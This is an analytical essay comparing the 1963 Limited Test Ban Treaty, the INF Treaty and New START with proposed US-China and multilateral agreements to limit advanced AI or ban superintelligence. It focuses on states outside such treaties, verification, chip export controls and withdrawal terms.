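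The dispute concerns the same range of yields that divided the negotiators in 1995. A test of 100 tons to a kiloton could help China improve its warhead designs, while one barely large enough to start a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety and for some simple designs. If China did test, it still had some use for testing when it signed the ban. China Daily presents the small number of Chinese tests as a sign of restraint, but running so few may also have left China's designers with less data for simulation than the Americans have.

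Trump's order had not led to a nuclear test by late September 2026, and the energy secretary had denied plans for one. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was seeking to have the United States and China visit each other's nuclear sites.

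Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), also urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites. These checks would not need approval from India, Pakistan or North Korea. They might reveal little about an event in 2020, but they could help show whether either country was preparing a new test.

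## When a two-power agreement survives capable states outside it

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The convention dates from 1969, but the principle comes from Roman law. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state accepts it expressly in writing (United Nations, 1980). France and China accepted no such obligation. When the International Court of Justice found in 1974 that France had to stop its atmospheric tests, it relied on France's own statements, not on the LTBT.

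Two leading powers also tend to design an agreement around the danger they see in each other. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. The LTBT helped calm relations between Washington and Moscow, but it did not make France more confident in American protection or remove the American weapons near China.

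France and China were also not ordinary free riders, who enjoy a benefit without contributing to it. They breathed cleaner air because the original parties stopped testing, but each wanted its own bomb. One theory of alliances predicts that weaker states will rely on a stronger ally for their defence. *Discounting the free ride* (2009) finds that Britain, France and China instead gave little weight to their allies' protection and paid for independent nuclear forces.

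Each party to a two-power treaty has to weigh what it gains from the other's restraint against what it loses through its own. An outsider can reduce the gain by doing the forbidden harm itself, or increase the loss by catching up. But harm that the outsider would do anyway is not a reason to leave the treaty, because leaving would not prevent it.

### Harm that adds up and harm that one state can cause alone

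A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute to it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is the amount everyone receives. The examples come from the economist Scott Barrett's chapter in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006).

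| Rule | Amount available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | X = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | X = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ | Discovering how to make a vaccine |

States can also contribute through restraint, and Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter on agreements about "what states ought not to do". World fallout follows the summation rule, meaning that the total is the sum of what each state produces. The original parties had produced about nine tenths of it, so they could prevent most of it by themselves.

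A ban works less well when a single state can cause the full harm by itself. Barrett's example is the release of a dangerous pathogen, which would put every country at risk wherever it happened. If two powers stopped work on such pathogens and a third continued, people everywhere would still be in danger.

How much the two powers would achieve depends on how dangerous the third state is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states each run an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a worldwide disaster in the next ten years. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If two of the states stop, it falls to 10 per cent, so their agreement is well worth making. But if the third state's risk is 90 per cent, the total falls only from about 92 to 90 per cent, and the two have given up the activity with little effect on the risk.

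Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than other public goods, because no contributor can count on the rest to make up for its failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where participants contributed in turn. The results strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. An outsider that fears the disaster as much as the parties do may therefore need little persuading, though this is not guaranteed. Drug-resistant germs that develop in one country can spread to all the others, yet Barrett found that governments had done very little to prevent them.

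A ban on a cumulative harm can also fail because the harmful activity moves to countries outside it. When some countries limit pollution, their industries' costs rise, business moves to countries without limits, and those countries pollute more. Nuclear testing did not move in this way, because France and China tested to develop their own weapons and the LTBT barred its parties from taking part in those tests.

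### How quickly an outsider catches up

Even if an outsider does little harm, it may gain on the parties while they hold back. In an example with invented numbers, suppose the parties lead by L = 24 months, meaning that the outsider needs 24 months to reach where they are today. Before the agreement, everyone advances at the same pace. Afterwards the outsider keeps that pace, while the parties slow to a fraction s of it. Their lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the outsider catches up after L / (1 − s) months.

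| What the parties do | s | Months until the outsider draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Halt completely | 0 | 24 |
| Continue at half speed | 0.5 | 48 |
| Continue at three-quarters speed | 0.75 | 96 |
| Continue at full speed by another route | 1 | Never |

The LTBT was close to the last row, since American and Soviet designers could do most of their work underground.

If the parties do halt, they have to decide to restart well before the outsider catches up. Suppose the outsider would catch up at month 24, and the parties must give three months' notice and then spend nine months rebuilding their programmes. They would have to decide by month 12 just to be working again by then, and by month 6 to keep a six-month lead. The three months match the LTBT's notice period, and the United States shortened its rebuilding time by staying ready to test. Finke uses similar reasoning to recommend four months'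 notice for an AI treaty, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre.

The example assumes that the outsider's pace does not change, but a latecomer can move faster if it knows what is possible or has help. China got from its first test to a hydrogen bomb in less than half the time the United States had needed. Its lag behind the Americans was 19 years at the first test and less than 15 at the hydrogen bomb, although they had kept working on their weapons. If the outsider advances at p times the old pace, it catches up after L / (p − s) months. With p = 1.5, it would close a 24-month lead in 48 months even if the parties never slowed down.

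But a country can match the leaders' weapon designs without matching their strength. China had a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its arsenal was far smaller than the American one. The leaders have more time than the formula suggests when an outsider has to build its weapons one by one, and less when a single breakthrough gives it everything it needs.

### Watching the outsider, and changing its mind

The parties can wait longer if they can see what the outsider is doing. Other governments could tell roughly how far French and Chinese designers had got from the debris and shock waves of their tests. If the two countries had been able to work unseen, the Americans would have had to plan for the worst case. In the example, if the parties think the lead could be anywhere from 18 to 24 months, they have to decide six months earlier than if they knew it was 24.

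They can also try to bring the outsider in. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts members' trade with countries that stay out and, under amendments agreed in 1990, compensates developing countries for the extra cost of complying. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) describes Barrett's contrast between this treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which limited only the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 others free to pollute. Anomaly replies that design was not the only difference, because ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Similarly, France and China gave up atmospheric tests once underground testing was a workable substitute.

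Sometimes an outsider shares the parties' goal but cannot afford to pursue it. Some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox on their own, and about $100 million in foreign aid over ten years helped to eradicate the disease. Persuading France to join the test ban in 1963 was harder, because the obvious thing to offer was warhead data, which would have worked against the treaty's aim of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

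Barrett argues that a threat must be severe enough to change a country's behaviour and also credible, meaning that those making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. A threat to bomb China's nuclear plants would have been severe enough but hardly credible. Refusing France export licences was a credible measure, but it was too mild to change French behaviour.

The original parties could enforce the treaty between themselves much more easily. If the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests, the United States could resume its own and would have had strong reason to. France's refusal did not weaken that threat.

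### Two treaties under more strain

The LTBT is an easy test of these conditions because France and China were so far behind in 1963. China mattered more in the last years of two later treaties between Washington and Moscow.

| Treaty | What the parties gave up | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Test underground |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft |
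| New START, 2010 | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Keep warheads in storage and deploy shorter-range nuclear weapons |

### The INF Treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. American officials justified the withdrawal by pointing to Russian violations, but they also complained about China, which had never joined and was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues that China was the main strategic reason. The treaty prevented the United States from placing intermediate-range missiles in Asia to offset the Chinese build-up. As evidence, he cites the Trump administration's push for a three-way agreement with Russia and China soon after announcing the withdrawal.

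That push is weak evidence. Some critics at the time thought it was an insincere attempt to undercut New START. If they were right, we can learn little from it about why the United States left the INF Treaty. The treaty had also lasted 32 years with China outside it, so China's freedom to build missiles was not enough to end it at once.

The two explanations are compatible. If Russia was cheating, the United States was getting less from the treaty, and China's missiles made its own restraint a greater disadvantage. If Russia had complied, the United States would have had to give up a working ban in Europe to field new missiles in Asia. It would have gained less from leaving if China had not had such missiles. Russian violations probably also made leaving easier to justify.

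Like the LTBT, the INF Treaty left another route open, but a less useful one. Under the LTBT, designers could still develop working warheads by testing underground. The INF Treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, but these are different weapons from missiles on trucks, and they take up space that the navy or air force may need for something else. The Americans could answer China without leaving the treaty, but less conveniently than they could have answered it with new warheads after 1963.

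### New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that the treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, which the parties had used in 2021 (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). The parties could still have kept to its limits voluntarily. Four months before the treaty expired, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had proposed that Russia and the United States respect the main limits for another year while they negotiated. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

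American officials gave China as the main reason for letting New START expire. The day before the expiry, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). DiNanno expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and called it irresponsible to keep the American and Russian limits while China was not bound by them (The Washington Times, 2026).

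On that forecast, China's whole stockpile in 2030 could still be smaller than the number of strategic warheads New START let each party deploy. But the Americans were counting China's warheads together with Russia's. If Russia deployed 1,550 strategic warheads and China had 1,000 of all kinds, the United States would face 2,550 with 1,550 of its own. Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, reports American concern that Russia and China might act together. The Americans had less reason to fear this in 1963, because China was quarrelling with Moscow. A country outside a treaty that might side with one party against the other can therefore strain the treaty long before its arsenal matches theirs.

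Other complaints about New START concerned Russia and would have stood even if China had no nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Rubio argued that Moscow had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States could only "bind itself unilaterally" or try something new. DiNanno objected that the treaty did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia had more. He called this an "intolerable disadvantage", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

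Rubio was wrong to suggest that the United States would have been alone in observing the limits. Putin had offered to observe them too. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* records that on 12 February his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would do so for as long as the United States did. But the Americans had reason to worry about verifying Russian compliance. The treaty had allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, which the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted, and a promise to keep the limits would not by itself have brought the inspectors back.

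In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, blames Trump for letting the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a successor. Kimball campaigns for arms control, but Washington's refusal of Putin's offer supports his criticism. Keeping the limits for one more year would have made little difference against a Chinese force that American officials expected to pass 1,000 warheads around 2030. China's growing force is a better explanation for why Washington wanted a wider treaty than for why it would not keep the old limits while it sought one.

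### Who else would have to join

Bringing China into an agreement would raise the question of which other countries should join. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who once directed treaty work at the defence ministry, told Averre that if Trump wanted China included, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should join too. Russia says it needs its weapons to deter Britain and France as well as the United States, but it has no quarrel with China. Buzhinsky also thought it unfair that Britain might inspect Russia's whole arsenal in return for letting Russia see a few submarines. In 1963 each leading power also worried about a different outsider, but neither refused to limit itself until that country signed.

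China calls a three-way limit "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons if they stopped their build-up, and that this would be hard for him. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to discuss nuclear risks but set no limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This may leave some room for a bargain, though the five recognized nuclear powers have held formal talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

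Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the first two negotiate a successor to New START. This would spare the other three the detailed limits that the two largest powers need. But China would have to stop building while it was still far behind, and it has objected to arrangements of that kind since 1963.

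## What the case implies for agreements on AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model a country may build. The United States and China, where most of the leading development takes place, have so far agreed only to discuss the risks and warn each other of serious incidents. Some researchers and campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work. Some countries able to build it might not sign such a ban, just as France and China refused to sign the LTBT.

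### The American and Chinese talks

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The name does not mean that the two sides agreed to restrain AI that surpasses people.

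On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

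At Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

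These steps are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 than to the LTBT. Neither the United States nor China has given up any kind of AI development, so other countries have nothing to refuse yet. The two are also still in dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Under the most detailed treaty proposal, the two governments would jointly control the world's supply of those chips.

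### How far behind the others are

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China would draw level in about that time if the Americans stopped on their own and China continued at its present pace. The American lead in nuclear weapons was far longer, since China exploded its first device 19 years after the United States did.

There is less recent evidence about everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It does not name that developer's country, and the estimate is now a year old. It also points out that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so catching up with the leaders might not be enough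 to build it.

The most likely third states are the rich democracies known in this debate as middle powers. The research organization Forethought lists Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as having influence over AI. Some matter more for the hardware they make than for their AI models. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

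Countries outside the two leaders can also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish such models, so China's seven-month lag roughly indicates how far the best open-weight models trail the leading American models. A country that downloads one can study and modify it, though this does not give the country the ability to train a successor. France and China had nothing comparable when they began their nuclear programmes.

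### Starting with two powers

*The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for starting with the United States and China. The institute believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. It argues that the two countries have good reasons to mistrust each other but should work together against a threat that could destroy them both.

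Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, add practical reasons. No agreement could work without these two countries, and an agreement can adapt more quickly if few governments have to approve changes. They expect nearly all other states to follow, because Washington and Beijing could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure and impose sanctions on states that refused. They describe one possible path in which the two countries first exchange promises, such as not being the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and then gradually bring in other states.

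The LTBT gives this view some support. More than a hundred governments soon signed it, but France and China still refused. A two-power agreement on AI might likewise attract almost every country except the few whose refusal would matter.

### Binding everyone

Scher and colleagues also give the strongest argument against limiting an agreement to two countries. If only the cautious developers halt, the others will carry on towards superintelligence, and a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They therefore want an agreement that eventually covers every country, with the United States and China enforcing it. They agree with supporters of a purely bilateral deal that it should start with those two.

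Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed this, few would refuse to join a treaty, since they would gain nothing by staying out.

But governments may not believe it. China's leaders accepted that nuclear war would be terrible and still wanted nuclear weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and powerful would have a similar reason to refuse a halt. Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 even the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to agree to one.

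### Middle powers first

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (NUS Asia Research Institute), Alex Capri wants middle powers to build new institutions of their own. His model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pool their money and share its machines under a treaty. Members of such a body could gain expertise and common rules without waiting for the United States and China.

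A bolder version would have middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They cannot win the race, so without a coalition they would have to trust a superpower to control the technology and then respect their independence. The coalition would begin with economic pressure and could ultimately claim a right of self-defence. The United States could undermine this plan by pressing members to leave one at a time. American or Chinese leaders might also accept large economic losses to get superintelligence first if they thought it was only a few years away.

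Forethought gives nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and leave middle powers far behind, and suggests that these countries use Washington's need for their help against China as leverage. This only works while the United States and China are rivals. If the two countries reached an agreement, the middle powers would lose much of their leverage, so they might oppose it for the same reason de Gaulle distrusted a settlement between Washington and Moscow.

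### What the 2025 draft treaty would do to outsiders

Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty that would limit training, the computation that creates or alters a model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model (3 × 10²⁴). Developers would need permission for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also have to use declared facilities, open to inspection, to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

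The draft covers non-parties much more extensively than the LTBT did. Under Article I, each party must help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to "dissuade and prevent" the development of superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. Only parties may own or operate chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Under Article VI, parties must presume against any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party, and even sales of other advanced chips require authorization.

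Non-parties could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too. They hope that the right to own chips will persuade countries to join. This right is a better inducement than the hints of nuclear help given to France in 1963, because members would use the chips under supervision and so would not undermine the treaty's aim.

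| | LTBT | 2025 draft on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | A majority of parties, including all three original ones | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| Supplies to outsiders | No help with forbidden explosions | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment, with few exceptions |
| Force against outsiders | No provision | Sabotage, seizure or military action as a last resort |
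| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months, while giving up or disabling AI chips and factories |

Article XII allows a party to act against anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

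A country that never joined would have made no such promise and could retaliate. Several possible holdouts, including France, Russia and India, have nuclear weapons. Attacking their data centres would be so dangerous that the threat might not be credible unless the attackers were sure superintelligence was close. An attack could also hit the wrong target, as an American strike on Baotou would have in 1963.

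The terms for members are also more unequal than those France refused. Any training run above the lower limit would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. A French government could therefore have to let American and Chinese officials decide what its companies trained in France. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave room on the council for more members, which they will probably need.

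### How an agreement would end

Finke assumes a weaker agreement, which caps the computing power developers may use for training. In this scenario, China and the members of NATO sign, while some countries with less but still significant AI ability stay out. Finke asks when the signatories should raise the cap or end the agreement.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an AI agreement should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. Finke thinks a good condition for ending an agreement would, in order of importance, measure whether the risks had fallen, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify and have some precedent. These aims conflict; for example, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't measure whether the risks have fallen, and developers could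 spend the last years preparing to race as soon as it passed.

Finke recommends setting up a new organization at the start and giving it a fixed period to work out the conditions for safe development. During that period, a country could withdraw because of extraordinary events. Experts could help judge the risk, but governments might not accept their judgement if they cared about different dangers, such as unemployment rather than loss of control.

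Finke thinks a treaty without a withdrawal clause could still fail because of an outsider. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that this could happen if a non-signatory became able to build more advanced AI than the signatories. But the article applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had studied the LTBT would have foreseen this one. They would be safer writing a withdrawal clause that covered it, as Harriman did with a Chinese test in mind.

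The two proposals differ over how easy leaving should be. Finke's requires four months' notice, which would let signatories respond to an outsider that was catching up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large groups of chips, because they fear that one departure would restart the race. Their rule would make it very hard for a member to protect itself by leaving, so the agreement would depend much more on stopping outsiders. Finke's would keep that protection but make the agreement easier to abandon.

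### What the parties could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) looks at three things governments might want to verify: where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine.

Inspectors could begin the first task at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by exchanging signals with it, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This would require better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

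Checking what chips are doing is harder. Operators could keep records of their work, and inspectors could repeat some of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. These chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run, which moves much more data. Inspectors could check tests by running a model inside protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, although they would still need to know that it was the right model.

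Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements with enough political will, but that most of the methods for doing so need years of development. For countries outside an agreement, the bigger problem is that the methods generally depend on access that those countries would have no duty to give. Governments would have to monitor them through intelligence, informants and records of chip sales.

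Scher and colleagues think a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding sites below 100. An atmospheric nuclear test was far easier to detect.

Better training methods would make detection harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training runs stay the same length, the number of chips needed will fall at the same rate.

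| Years from now | Chips needed for the same result | Chance of finding them from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Very good |
| 2 | about 11,000 | Probably good |
| 4 | about 1,200 | Uncertain |
| 6 | about 140 | Poor |

The draft treaty would try to stop this trend by banning research that makes AI more capable. But the ban would not bind outsiders, whose researchers could keep reducing the number of chips needed for a training run. Spreading a run over many small sites would make it even harder to find. Members that could detect an outsider's run in the agreement's first years might therefore lose that ability later, whereas monitoring of nuclear tests improved after 1963.

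### The chip supply

In one respect, governments are better placed to control AI than they were to control nuclear weapons. France apparently got around American export controls by buying from Sweden, but advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures the most important part, and two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need.

This makes an embargo plausible, but the United States and China could not run one alone, because several of these companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In 1963 the original parties could stop their own tests whether or not France agreed. A two-power agreement on AI would need help from some of the countries it left out, even if those countries never trained a leading model. The middle powers that make the equipment therefore probably have a stronger claim to join the negotiations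 than France or China had.

Taiwan also raises an old difficulty, because Beijing would object to any treaty that treated the island as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by it, and it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

An embargo would also take time to work. Outsiders could keep using chips they already owned, though these usually last only a few years. China is building its own supply chain, and other countries might do the same if they expected to lose access, much as China continued its nuclear programme after Soviet help ended.

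### Copying, theft and private companies

A country that obtained a bomb design in 1963 still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas one that steals an AI model has a finished product. It can copy the model exactly and run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that accusations of AI theft were already part of the rivalry between the United States and China when the two countries discussed warning each other of accidents.

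An outsider that stole the parties' models could erase their lead overnight, so estimates of how long outsiders need to catch up are useful only if developers protect their models. The parties also could not recall open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using those already released and propose limiting further training of them to 10²³ FLOP, but outsiders with enough chips could ignore that limit.

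Governments ran all the nuclear programmes of 1963, but private companies build most leading AI models and make money from them. This also complicates a treaty on AI but need not defeat it. The LTBT already obliged each party to prevent forbidden explosions anywhere under its control, and governments could pass laws that place similar limits on companies.

But a company might move to a country outside the agreement, as polluting industries sometimes do, and take its engineers with it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, so a few departures could greatly help an outsider. Monitoring is also easier with so few researchers, because intelligence services could keep track of a few thousand people.

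### Looking for an underground route

A cap on computing power alone, like the one Finke assumes, would still let AI developers improve their models with better data and methods, much as the 1963 treaty let its parties keep testing underground. Finke expects developers to do so. That might make governments more willing to accept the cap, and it would make it harder for an outsider to overtake the participants.

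Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout, but better training methods would leave the danger of a superintelligence in place. They would also make it easier for others to build one, because the same model would need fewer chips.

The 2025 draft closes this route by banning the research as well. Developers could still run existing models and get permission for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions are valuable, and users would lose less under the treaty because of them. But none of them would allow a government that wanted superintelligence for military power to get it. The parties would therefore be giving up much more than the Americans and Soviets did, and an outsider's progress would worry them sooner.

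A cap might still be useful if the danger came mainly from moving too fast, since it would slow the leaders and give safety researchers more time. But it would be a poor substitute for a ban if even slow progress led to a system nobody could control.

### One developer or many

Some harm from AI, such as lost jobs and routine fraud, probably adds up as more people use the technology, much as fallout did with each test. The United States and China could reduce much of this harm by restraining their own companies.

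A superintelligence that escaped control would cause the other kind of harm, the kind one developer could bring about alone. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and that the world has lived with this. They think the world could not live with even one superintelligence. An engineered pandemic would raise the same problem if a less advanced model could help someone start one, and many more countries could build such a model.

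Even then, a halt by the two leading powers might gain a couple of years, which could be useful. Whether that outweighs the downsides of a halt depends on how governments use the time. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but that the problem could take decades to solve. Two countries could not hold back everyone else for that long by restraining only themselves.
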